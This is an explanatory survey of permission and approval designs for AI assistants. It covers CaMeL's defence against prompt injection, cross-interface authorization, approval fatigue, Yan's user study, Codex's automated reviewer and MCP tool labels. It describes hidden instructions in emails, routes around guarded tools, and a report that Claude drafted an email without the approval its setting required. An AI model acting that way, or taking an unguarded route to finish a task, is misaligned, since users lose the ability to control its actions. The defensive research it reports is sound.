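Suppose a user types "send Bob the file he asked for". The planning model receives this sentence and a list of tools, but none of the user's email. It writes a short program that finds Bob's latest message, extracts the name of the file he wants, fetches that file, looks up Bob's address in the contacts and sends him the file. Ordinary software then runs the program line by line.

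The second line requires interpreting Bob's message, so the software passes the text to an isolated reading model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer in the form the program expects, in this case a file name. If the message contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the reading model may well be fooled, but it cannot add a step to the program.

The attacker could still forge a message that makes the reading model return "tax return" instead of "holiday photos", and the program would fetch the wrong file without any change to its steps. CaMeL therefore attaches labels to every value. The file name's label shows that it came from an email, and the file's label lists the people who may read it. Any value computed from labelled data inherits the labels.

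The final check takes place just before the email goes out. A rule might allow an attachment to go only to people who already have access to it. Bob has access to the holiday photos, so the software sends them. He does not have access to the tax return, so the software blocks that email or asks the user. The check works even though both models worked as designed and neither detected a problem.

Labels show where data came from, but not whether it is true. The account numbers on a genuine plumber's invoice and a forged one get the same label because both come from an email. The software can refuse both payments or ask the user about both, much as NOMOS would. Bob will also have to wait for the user, even if he really does need the tax return.

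The split between models also makes some requests hard to carry out. In the example from Progent, the user asked the assistant to do whatever an email said. CaMeL's planning model cannot read that email, so it cannot plan the steps. According to Yu and colleagues' summary of the CaMeL results, attacks on AgentDojo fell to zero for some models. In the main configuration, 77% of tasks were completed with CaMeL and 84% without it. Across six configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points.

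The loss may be greater in daily use. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that includes longer tasks, changes of plan and useful instructions from third parties. An assistant has to follow such instructions to be of much help, whether they come from a recipe, a school's enrolment form or a landlord's directions for reading the meter.

### The work of writing rules

The methods above need accurate rules, and most users will never write one. A model can translate ordinary language into rules, but it makes mistakes that a harness then enforces exactly. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn the airline's policy and a shop's policy into rules, automatic checks had to repair or reject 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules because they could not work as written.

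One clause in the source policy required the agent to authenticate customers first. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no customer could have got past it. Another draft rule required the customer's approval just to check a flight's status. A human clerk would see what the policy meant, but a harness applies the rules as written.

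Software can find these faults fairly easily because they conflict with the list of tools. A rule can also be wrong even when it runs as written. In a trial on another set of tasks, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in sessions where the agent had done its job properly. The researchers found this problem by replaying old sessions against the new rules. A company with thousands of recorded sessions can do the same, but a family that has just set up an assistant has no past sessions to use.

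Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined how 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents let users set their own limits. They looked for three properties. Deterministic enforcement means the same call under the same rule always gets the same answer, with no AI model making the decision. A formal specification expresses the rule in a precise language, so software can check it for contradictions or compare it with another rule. Low user effort means people can state limits in ordinary words, or the system works them out from the request. Each property appeared in 11 or 12 of the proposals, but Michael and Roesner conclude that none fully achieved all three.

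That conclusion depends on how strictly one counts. A system called FORGE appears in the survey's lists for all three properties. FORGE has a model translate written policies into a logical language, but people review the result, which may be why FORGE did not qualify. The survey also leaves Progent off its low-effort list, although a model can write Progent's rules. With model-written rules, Progent lost 16.7 points of usefulness in the banking rerun. Combining the three properties may therefore be possible, but nobody has yet shown that the combination works well for ordinary users.

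The commercial agents were further from this goal. Michael and Roesner tried them in May and June 2026, and some may have changed since.

| Product | How the user could set limits | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each action | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Approve access to a folder when asked | The app had no way to withdraw access from an existing session |
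| Codex | Approve actions, or turn on review by an AI model | The AI review applied to every tool in the session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve each action that needed permission | There was no way to approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | It could open Gmail there without the permission it needed elsewhere |

The result for Claude is the most troubling because the product did not always do what the setting's label said. Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, and many users would be glad not to be asked about one. But a user who chooses "Needs approval" for a more serious action cannot predict when the model will act without it.

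Codex handled the same trade-off more openly. Its AI review was off by default, and users could see when it was on. Most of the commercial products let people change their permissions later, while only six of the 21 research proposals clearly did. The products' main weakness was that people had to choose between answering frequent approval requests, which brings its own problems, and leaving the decision to a model whose reasons they could not inspect.

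### Several routes to one effect

A correct rule can still fail if it covers only one way of performing an action. An assistant might delete an email by calling a mail tool, clicking a button in webmail or running a script. If the harness checks only the mail tool, the assistant can still delete the email in the other two ways. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that shares access to a software project. The on-screen dialog box has a check, but a typed command reaches the same stored data without one.

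This can happen without an attacker. When Progent blocks a call, its standard error message encourages the model to try other tools and finish the task. That is sensible in Progent because Progent checks every other tool call in the same way. In a product that guards only some of its tools, a model trying to finish the task could easily end up using an unguarded one.

Clicks are especially hard to check. A rule can compare the amount in a payment call with a limit of $240, but a click specifies only a position on the screen. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot yet handle tools that work this way. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click means little by itself but can still confirm a destructive action. A typed command or a direct request to another program is often easier to record and inspect, although a single one can do much more damage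 than a click.

Zhu and Wang propose writing rules about an action's effects instead of the tool used. Their software translates each action into a common description that includes the operation, the item affected, the recipient and the amount. The same rule then applies whether the assistant clicks, types a command or runs a script. An approval covers only one of these methods, because another may have different default settings. The software checks again immediately before the change takes place, in case the file or recipient has changed, and reports success only after the service confirms the change.

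They tested this with 12 kinds of effect and five kinds of route, for 60 combinations. The software gave the intended result in all 1,732 scenarios on each of two test systems. These scenarios were scripted, so they show that the design works as specified, but not that it would withstand a capable model looking for a way through. The guarantee also covers only registered routes. A company can register every route into its own calendar app, but an assistant that can write and run programs may find unregistered ones.

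It therefore helps to place the check as close as possible to the effect. Every email deletion has to pass through the mail server and every payment through the bank, whichever route the assistant took. However, the mail server and the bank do not have the user's instructions, so they can enforce a fixed limit but cannot check whether a particular deletion or payment was part of the task.

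## Asking the user before a sensitive action

Users can usually tell whether a deletion or payment was part of the task, unlike a mail server or a bank. Many assistants therefore stop before a sensitive action and show an approval request, which holds the action until the user allows or refuses it. The user can apply knowledge that no rule contains, such as whether the family wanted a plumber's annual service contract. But approval requests require the user's attention, perhaps many times a day, and people often approve things they never asked for.

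### When the user decides

The most direct method is to ask the user before each action. Claude's settings allow this, and in Anthropic's example a user lets Claude read the calendar at any time but has it ask before sending invitations. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes a similar choice for agents that teams share, and suggests requiring approval for editing a spreadsheet, sending an email or adding a calendar event. A mistaken approval usually does more harm with an email than with a spreadsheet, which the user can often restore.

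Approving each action works well for short tasks. When a task takes dozens of steps, Anthropic says, the requests slow users down, and users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Its coding tool, Claude Code, therefore has a Plan Mode, which shows the user all the intended steps before it acts. The user can edit the plan, approve it as a whole and still step in later. Anthropic finds that users tend to care most about having a say in the overall strategy, though it gives no figures.

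A plan also shows the user how steps combine. A user might approve "read the bank statements" and "write to an internet company" separately, but hesitate on seeing them together. However, the assistant writes its plan before doing the work. A plan to pay the plumber's invoice would read "find the invoice, pay it, confirm", with no amount or account number, because the assistant has not opened the invoice yet. Anthropic notes that agents often run into things their plan did not cover. Approving a plan is therefore a poor substitute for approving the payment, but it could replace the requests to search the mailbox and open the attachment.

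Users can decide even earlier by setting standing rules, which allow a kind of action, require the assistant to ask first, or forbid it. OpenAI's dots have a Custom Rules feature for setting such preferences, and users choose what a dot can do on its own. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* (2026) starts from the difference between letting an assistant find a better deal on an internet bill and letting it sign the user up with a new provider. A rule could allow the search but require approval before the sign-up.

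The remaining option is to have a second model answer in the user's place. Dots go through a separate check before they act. OpenAI has published more detail about the equivalent for Codex, its coding agent, which normally works inside a sandbox and has to ask before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent can take over those requests, approving or denying each one based on what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It gives a reason for each denial so that Codex can look for a safer way to continue.

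In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, which a user approving actions by hand would have had to review, went to the reviewing agent. It approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

### What an approval request should contain

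A user can judge a request only if it describes what will happen. It should state the action's effect, the recipient, the amount of money or data involved, and whether the action can be undone. These invented examples show the difference.

| Action | Hard to judge | Possible to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Allow the assistant to use Bank payments? | Pay $240 to Hill Plumbing, account ending 4471, from the household account. The assistant cannot reverse this payment. |
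| Email | Allow `send_email`? | Email your landlord two photos of the boiler and your mobile number. You cannot recall the email once it has gone. |
| Deletion | Continue cleaning up the mailbox? | Permanently delete 312 emails from 2019 to 2021. You will not be able to restore them. |

A 2026 study of 290 reports of file damage found 31 in which the approval request was uninformative. A user who sees only the name of a command has little to judge it by except the assistant's record, which may be a long series of correct actions.

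The harness should fill in the recipient and the amount from the tool call, because a compromised model could describe a payment to a stranger as a payment to the plumber. The approval should cover only what the user saw, so if the assistant changes the account number afterwards, the harness needs to ask again. An unanswered request should count as a refusal, because the user may be asleep.

A request for approval can be accurate and still not alert the user to a problem. If the assistant asks to pay a forged invoice, the request would correctly show the account number on the invoice, but few people would recognize that it isn't their plumber's. A note that the household has never paid this account before would help more than a longer description of the payment.

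### Checking who is answering

Pressing "allow" doesn't identify the person who agreed. Voice assistants had this problem early on. In January 2017, a six-year-old girl in Dallas ordered a dollhouse and several pounds of cookies through her family's Echo speaker. When a San Diego television station covered the story, a presenter repeated the girl's words on air, and viewers complained that their own speakers had tried to order dollhouses.

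With added authentication, the user must prove their identity as well as approve the action. Amazon lets Echo owners set a four-digit code that a person must speak before Alexa places an order. A phone assistant can require the user to unlock the phone before it reads out messages or opens a door. Banking apps often require a fingerprint or face scan, and an assistant can leave the last step of a payment to such an app.

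These checks protect against people as well as software. A visitor, or someone shouting through a window, can say "unlock the front door" as easily as the owner can. They can also say "yes", so asking for spoken confirmation doesn't keep them out. A code does if they don't know it, but a spoken code is the weakest of the three checks because anyone nearby can hear it and use it later. An unlocked phone is weak evidence that the owner approved the action if it was left on the kitchen table. A fingerprint is harder for someone else to use, though many phones accept a passcode instead, which a partner or teenage child may know.

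Authentication can also stop a compromised assistant from approving its own actions. An assistant that controls a browser can click any button in it, possibly including one marked "allow", but it cannot supply a fingerprint to the user's phone. A code gives this protection only if the user enters it outside the chat, somewhere the model cannot read.

Requiring a fingerprint does not make people read requests more carefully. Users who have stopped reading them will touch the sensor as automatically as they would press a button, and the log will then record their mistaken approval as properly authenticated. It therefore makes sense to reserve the fingerprint check for a few actions with serious consequences, where it also signals that the request is different from the previous ones.

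### Three designs compared

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about ordinary users. It compared three permission designs in a study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the user. The third group wrote their own standing rules.

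Everyone first answered eight questions about what an assistant should do by itself, covering four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The standing-rules group then chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each kind, with nothing selected in advance.

All the participants then supervised the same simulated day, with 18 scripted actions. The assistant sorted out an inbox and calendar in the morning, got its user to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for these jobs. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading the user's private messages.

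The descriptions met the standards above. They used plain language, included the data, recipient or amount involved, and hid the tool's technical name behind an icon. Every group saw the same descriptions, so unclear wording in one design cannot explain the results.

| | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
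| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the order and type of action, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from approving each action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went through in all three groups, so the stricter groups did not block more overreach by refusing everything.

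With standing rules, 35 people faced seven overreach actions each, for a total of 245. The assistant carried out 148 of these, or 60.4%, which is consistent with the paper's average of 4.2 out of seven per person and with the 39.6% blocked.

Yan assigned the first participants to groups at random, but later recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group, which was small. This could have distorted the comparison if the later recruits were more lenient. However, the gaps were larger among the 94 people who were originally assigned at random, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. Only 16 of those people were in the standing-rules group, so these estimates are less precise.

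### How "ask" let so much through

Only a standing rule of "allow" or "never" settles a decision in advance. The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, choosing "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four kinds of action, so they had nearly the same job as the group that approved everything.

The assistant asked users to approve 199 of the 245 overreach actions, and they allowed 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so users had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. Of the 35 participants, 33 approved at least one overreach action.

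The share blocked by this design has two parts:

Share blocked = share stopped by "never" rules + (share the user is asked about × share the user refuses)

With Yan's figures, this comes to 12.7% + (81.2% × 33.2%) = 39.6%. If people had refused 59.6% of the requests, as the group asked about each action did, the total would have been about 61%, slightly better than that group's rate. By this calculation, the rules themselves did no harm, and the design did badly because people with standing rules were much more likely to approve the requests they were asked about.

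This was true of every overreach action in the study. The table shows how often people who saw a request approved it.

| Overreach action | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
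| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

These percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat. Ten people had already ruled out access to private information, so the assistant never asked them about it, and the people it did ask were probably more relaxed. But this cannot explain the whole gap. Even if we count every action that people were not asked about as a refusal, the standing-rules group approved 133 out of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups.

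Some of the approvals were reasonable. A call to the airport does little harm, and a user who agrees to a $12 insurance policy has arguably changed the task rather than failed to supervise it. Yan counts both as overreach because the original request did not include them. The pattern holds without the airport call, though, with approval rates for the other six actions of 32% when people decided on each action, 40% with automated review and 61% with standing rules.

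Some approvals contradicted a person's own earlier answers, and these are harder to see as a change of plan. Before the simulated day, participants in the standing-rules group had answered "never" to questions matching 56 of the overreach actions they were later asked to approve. They approved 24 of the 56. The details of a case may have changed their minds, or it may be easier to say "never" about an imagined assistant than to a helpful one in the middle of a trip.

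Yan's study cannot show why the standing-rules group was more lenient. Tiredness is an unlikely reason, because the people who answered the most requests also refused the most overreach. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already made the important decisions, so that later requests seemed like a formality. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between them. This feeling did not indicate how well the safeguard worked, just as users in earlier studies felt confident while accepting wrong answers.

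The categories were also rather broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass, so "ask" was a sensible choice there. Both actions involving private information were overreach, and "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They did not know what the assistant would do, and a real assistant sometimes has good reason to read a bank statement.

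Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never", and is less cautious than it looks, because it only postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be less inclined to refuse. Before people choose a rule, Yan suggests showing them a few typical actions and an estimate of how often the assistant will interrupt them.

The study lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real accounts or money. People might refuse more requests when a lounge pass would really cost them $25, or they might approve more after six months without anything going wrong. The ranking of the three designs also depends on how often people choose "ask". If the rules had been narrower, for example one for each recipient or spending limit, people might have settled more decisions in advance instead of choosing "ask".

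### Predicting what the user would say

If people mostly answer the same way, software might learn to answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) for decisions about whether an assistant may share a user's data with a tool. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by responding to scenarios about health, money, entertainment and other subjects, and told them that some tools might be malicious or might collect more data than necessary.

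People's choices depended on the situation, the type of data and how much they cared about privacy. Within one kind of situation, however, each person tended to be consistent and often agreed with other participants. The researchers put a person's earlier decisions in a language model's input so that it could pick up the pattern. To use the agreement between people, they added collaborative filtering, the method that recommends films by finding people with similar tastes. The approach can handle new types of data, which assistants keep encountering.

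The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its "yes" predictions were right 92.8% of the time (precision), and it identified 85.2% of the actual "yes" cases (recall). If "yes" means permission to share, about seven of every 100 items the assistant shared would be ones the user wanted to keep private, and the assistant would withhold about 15 of every 100 items the user was willing to share.

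That may be good enough for a request to share a postcode with a delivery company, but probably not for medical records, because the user cannot get the data back. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system answered only the cases where it was confident, leaving the rest to the user. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but if the system were confident and wrong, its decision would still go through without anyone seeing a request.

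New users' decisions are the hardest to predict. Accuracy was only 66.9% when the system had no record of a person's earlier decisions. If the overall figures all describe the same set of predictions, they imply that about 70% of the answers were "yes", so always predicting "yes" would have been about as accurate. Accuracy improved by 10.8% once the system had the person's decisions on one to four earlier requests. An assistant could therefore ask fairly often in its first days and less often later.

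The predictions imitate participants' answers, and Wu and colleagues found that participants often gave too much permission or too little. Accurate predictions will therefore repeat those mistakes. The study also covered only access to data, and whether someone lets an assistant share their date of birth is weak evidence of whether it should delete their old emails. In Yan's experiment, people's earlier preferences were a poor guide to what they later approved.

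### The case for asking less

Unnecessary approval requests use up attention that users need for the important ones. People who have approved a long series of harmless actions learn that the answer is always yes, and they may approve the next request without reading it. This approval fatigue weakens the safeguard over time, even if the software doesn't change.

Trębacz and colleagues describe how frequent approval requests made Codex less safe. Some users approved commands without fully understanding them, because they were tired or lacked the expertise. Others switched to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox no longer blocks anything, or wrote very broad rules about which commands to allow. A sizable minority of the users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". Python is a programming language, so such a command can run almost any program, including one that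 deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

If professionals at an AI company do this, households presumably will too. After repeated requests, users may be tempted to press "always allow", which can turn one hurried decision into a permanent rule and lead to damage much later. In the study of 290 reports of file damage, approval was switched off in 80 (28%), so the safeguard was often absent when people needed it. The study doesn't show how much riskier it is to work without approval, because nobody knows how many people do so without an accident.

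Anthropic points out that an agent that stops to ask every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. For example, a dot that works overnight can do little if it has to wait for its owner to wake up and approve each website.

Having a second model review actions avoids the fatigue. In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, the Codex reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent was overeager, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. It also denied 99.3% of actions that came from certain kinds of prompt injection. People in Yan's study refused at most 60% of overreaching actions. The comparison is loose because OpenAI chose cases that could do serious harm, while Yan's included milder ones, such as a call to an airport. Still, the results suggest that people are not always stricter than a model.

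In Yan's automated design, the model let eight of the 18 actions run and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Every overreach action that ran in that group therefore ran because the user approved it after the model had flagged it.

### The case against

In the same example, the other three actions that the model flagged were necessary: throwing away a promotional email, deleting a duplicate itinerary and booking the ride to the airport. If the model had refused everything it was unsure about, it would have blocked all the overreach but also left the user without a ride. Only the user could settle these cases, because the model could not reliably tell a wanted purchase from an unwanted one.

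Many household decisions depend on the user's preferences. A reviewer may flag deleting a thousand emails as dangerous, but it can't determine whether a tenant would rather keep their mobile number from the landlord. Coding is easier because there is often a written security policy and most dangerous actions are easy to recognize.

OpenAI's evidence on convenience also has limits. In a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%, so it seldom blocks actions that users would allow. But if some of those users were approving out of fatigue, as the company says they do, agreement with them is not evidence of good judgment. OpenAI's testers also found cases where the reviewer approved commands it should have stopped, and Trębacz and colleagues write that nobody should treat it as a guarantee of security. A company that sells agents has an interest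 in letting them run longer without interruption, though it also has to deal with the consequences when they cause damage.

In Yan's study, asking for approval worked best when the assistant asked about every action. This fits poorly with the argument that frequent requests tire people, at least over a single session. People needed about eight seconds per decision, and approving all 18 actions took only 13 seconds longer on average than writing rules and answering 11 requests. The confidence interval ranged from the rules saving 46 seconds to adding 21, so they may have saved no time. Yan expects the savings to grow over a longer day, because people write the rules only once.

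Seeing fewer requests did not make people more careful with them, either. The group with automated review saw 10 requests instead of 18, seven of them for overreach, and approved slightly more of the overreach than the group that saw everything. One possible explanation is that ordinary requests make overreach easier to notice, as when a request to read the bank account follows requests to add a calendar entry and message a roommate. Another is that people trusted the assistant more because they knew a model was checking it. The difference between the two groups was small and may be due to chance.

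Apart from accuracy, another reason to ask is that people have to live with the contracts an assistant signs and the things it publishes in their name. Many will want to make these decisions themselves, even if a model would decide the same way. This applies more to a public post than to the choice of a parking space. It is a good argument for asking before the assistant makes commitments or statements to other people, but not before it opens each website while looking for a plumber.

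### Asking less without giving up the decision

Some designs reduce interruptions but leave the user in charge. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions. For example, the assistant announces that it is about to archive some old emails, waits a few seconds and goes ahead unless the user cancels. A user who misses the announcement can restore the emails. The same countdown would be dangerous for a payment, because silence would count as consent to something irreversible.

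The assistant could also propose narrower rules based on the user's past decisions. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, it might suggest allowing messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. This would give users an option between "ask every time" and "allow everything". Having only those two choices seems to have pushed Yan's participants towards "ask".

Such proposals assume that people's approvals reflect what they want. Software practitioners in an October 2026 study warned that repeated approval may show fatigue rather than preference. An assistant that learns from approvals given out of fatigue would treat them as permanent permission and stop asking the questions that might have revealed the mistake. Predictions like those Wu and colleagues tested have the same problem if the system trains on approvals from daily use instead of considered answers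 in a study.

A harness could help to separate the two by recording how long each request was on the screen, whether the user opened the details, and whether the user ever refuses anything. Ten approvals of payments to the same plumber, each given within a second, are weak grounds for a rule. Three approvals and one refusal, when the amount was wrong, are much better grounds, and the rule could then include a spending limit as well as a payee. The assistant would still have to ask the user to confirm the rule, and that request should show which future payments would go through without another question.

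## How actions and features are classed as sensitive

An assistant can safely ask for approval less often only if it still asks about sensitive actions, so it needs a way to identify them. A company can write a fixed list, the maker of each tool can label it, or a model can judge each case. All three methods use much the same criteria, which can conflict.

### Four criteria

How sensitive an action or feature is depends first on how much harm it could cause, since a wrong payment of $5,000 matters more than one of $5. It also depends on whether the action can be undone, how sensitive the data is, and how other people are affected.

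Reversibility is hard to classify. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) used workshops with 12 specialists to develop a scheme for classifying phone actions. They started with three grades of reversibility and found that these were too few. Some apps let users retract a message, but only for about two minutes. An order is easy to cancel before it ships and harder afterwards, and even a cancelled order can leave confirmation emails behind. The workshops also led the researchers to add effects on other people to the scheme. When pairs of trained annotators later classified recorded phone actions, they agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time.

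The criteria conflict when an assistant reads a bank record. Reading changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo, but it exposes the user's income, debts and shopping habits. Yan, whose user study compared three permission designs, also built a tool classification scheme that covers this case. It has separate entries for what a tool does, what kind of data it handles, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.

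The ratings for each criterion still have to be combined, and the result depends on the method. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3, and reading a bank record scores 1 for direct harm, 0 for irreversibility, 3 for data and 0 for effects on other people. The average is 1, which makes the action look mild. Taking the highest score gives 3, but it also gives 3 to an email confirming lunch, because the email can't be unsent.

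Irreversibility makes more sense as something that worsens a harm than as a harm in itself. Under one workable rule, the assistant asks the user before acting if the direct harm, the sensitivity of the data or the effect on others is high, or if any of these is moderate and the user could not undo the result. Otherwise it goes ahead.

### Fixed lists

Phones have long used a short list of protected features, such as location, and ask the user before an app uses one. A fixed list classes each feature the same way every time, and anyone can check it. The most likely mistake is leaving something out. Wu and colleagues note that earlier research on voice assistants managed access to only 15 types of data, whereas newer assistants keep encountering unlisted types.

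*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found such gaps in the source code of 41 open-source programs, comprising 25 applications and 16 developer toolkits. One application, LobeHub, asked for confirmation only for certain typed commands and files containing passwords or keys. Another, Cherry Studio, asked only for listed tools on its own preset file server. Neither would have asked before an ordinary deletion through a tool the user had added.

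Leaving an action off a list of sensitive actions is dangerous if the software allows everything that is not listed. In Yan's user study, five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories that people wrote rules for, and ran automatically. Unlocking a front door would also have run automatically. It is safer to list the safe actions and have the software ask about everything else, because a forgotten feature then only causes an unnecessary question.

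### Labels from the tool's maker

A tool's maker should know what the tool does, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, lets makers attach four yes-or-no hints. These indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). By default, software should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes.

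Many tool makers don't use the labels. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools from MCP's official registry and found that 26% had no labels. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labelled all of them. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no labels. Only 3.1% of all the tools were labelled as destructive.

The programs that run assistants mostly ignore the labels too. Yao and colleagues examined 41 of these programs. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool used the labels to decide when to ask the user for approval, and the code editor VS Code did not ask about tools marked read-only. In 39 of the 41, including VS Code, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the program either asked anyway or did not ask at all.

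Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every application prompted the user for approval unless a label declared the tool safe. They paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications. By default, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval, and the cautious rule would cut this to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involved destructive tools whose own labels declared them read-only or non-destructive. But the rule would also lead to more prompts about harmless tools. Among tools that had looked suspicious but turned out to be harmless, the share of pairs in which the user is prompted would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

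Even an accurate label can miss what makes a tool sensitive. None of the four hints describes how sensitive the data is, although GitHub and OpenAI staff had drafted a proposal for labels that would by March 2026. The MCP blog suggests that software might skip the confirmation for a read-only tool from a trusted maker, but such a tool could read bank records. A label also describes only one tool, so it cannot show when several tools together make up the lethal trifecta.

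### When the description is wrong

A maker can also give a tool the wrong label, carelessly or on purpose. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a model to compare tools' descriptions with their code. They found a mismatch in 9.93% of 19,200 tools, and 35% of the 2,214 servers (programs that offer tools to an assistant) had at least one. One tool's description said it converted a "local PDF file", but its code uploaded the file to an outside service. Another's description said it would ask for explicit approval before placing an order on an exchange, but its code placed the order without asking.

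Most of the mismatches were less alarming. The most common kind was a tool described as doing more than it could. Undeclared side effects accounted for about a quarter of the mismatches, or roughly 2.5% of all the tools, but users can't easily tell which tools have them. A rule against sending files to outsiders won't stop the PDF converter if the software classes it as a local tool.

For this reason, the MCP maintainers advise treating labels from untrusted makers as information only, and using sandboxes or network controls for anything that needs a guarantee. If the harness blocks the converter's internet connection, the file stays on the computer regardless of the converter's description.

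### A model that classifies tools

Yan tested whether a model could do the labelling instead. From a collection of 538 tools on 36 MCP servers, three people independently labelled 120, including many that were ambiguous or high-stakes. Their agreement was 0.88 for the type of action and 0.89 for the other two entries, on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Yan used 20 of the 120 tools to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100.

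The model identified the main action correctly for 90% of the unseen tools, but its full set of action labels matched the human labels for only 69%. A tool can do several things. For example, a booking tool might buy a ticket and email the itinerary to everyone on the trip. If the model labels it "spend" but omits "send", a user's rule against sending messages would not stop the email.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. Using the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. A missed danger is usually the worse mistake because the action runs without anyone knowing there was a decision to make, while a user can answer a needless question by pressing "allow".

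Asking the user to confirm a payment can cost far less than making a wrong one. By a rough estimate, an eight-second question uses about four cents of the user's time, valued at $20 an hour. If a wrong payment would cost $240 and the user would always catch it when asked, asking is worthwhile once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 1 in 5,400. If the user would catch only half of the wrong payments, the threshold is about 1 in 2,700.

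This calculation doesn't justify asking about everything, because it leaves out the attention that each needless question uses up. When Yan's software asked the user whenever the model was unsure, missed dangers fell from 14% to 11% and unnecessary interventions rose from 4% to 7%. Harmless tools may be far more common than forbidden ones, and if 100 tools out of 1,000 were forbidden, the change would catch three more of them and interfere with 27 more harmless ones. Asking only when the model is unsure also cannot catch confident mistakes, and the model was confident about all but three of the 120 tools.

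When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five of the tools received different action labels across runs. Yan's software stores the model's first answer, which makes the assistant's behavior predictable but also preserves the answer if it is wrong.

The model and the human annotators read only the tools' names, descriptions and required inputs. The 90% figure therefore measures their agreement about what the descriptions mean, and they could all have misclassified the PDF converter in the same way. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions and concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

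### Contextual integrity

Yan's classifier labels a tool once, before anyone uses it. But whether an assistant should pass on information often depends on who will receive it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea in 2004 as contextual integrity, the theory that whether a flow of information is proper depends on the norms of its setting. For example, it is proper for a laboratory to send a test result to the patient's doctor, but not for the doctor to send it to the patient's employer.

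*Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, a study of voice interfaces with older adults, describes a flow of information by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it moves, such as confidentiality. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) describes a model that receives these facts about each proposed flow between agents and allows or blocks it. The model also checks what information the recipient already has, since two harmless facts can reveal a third when combined.

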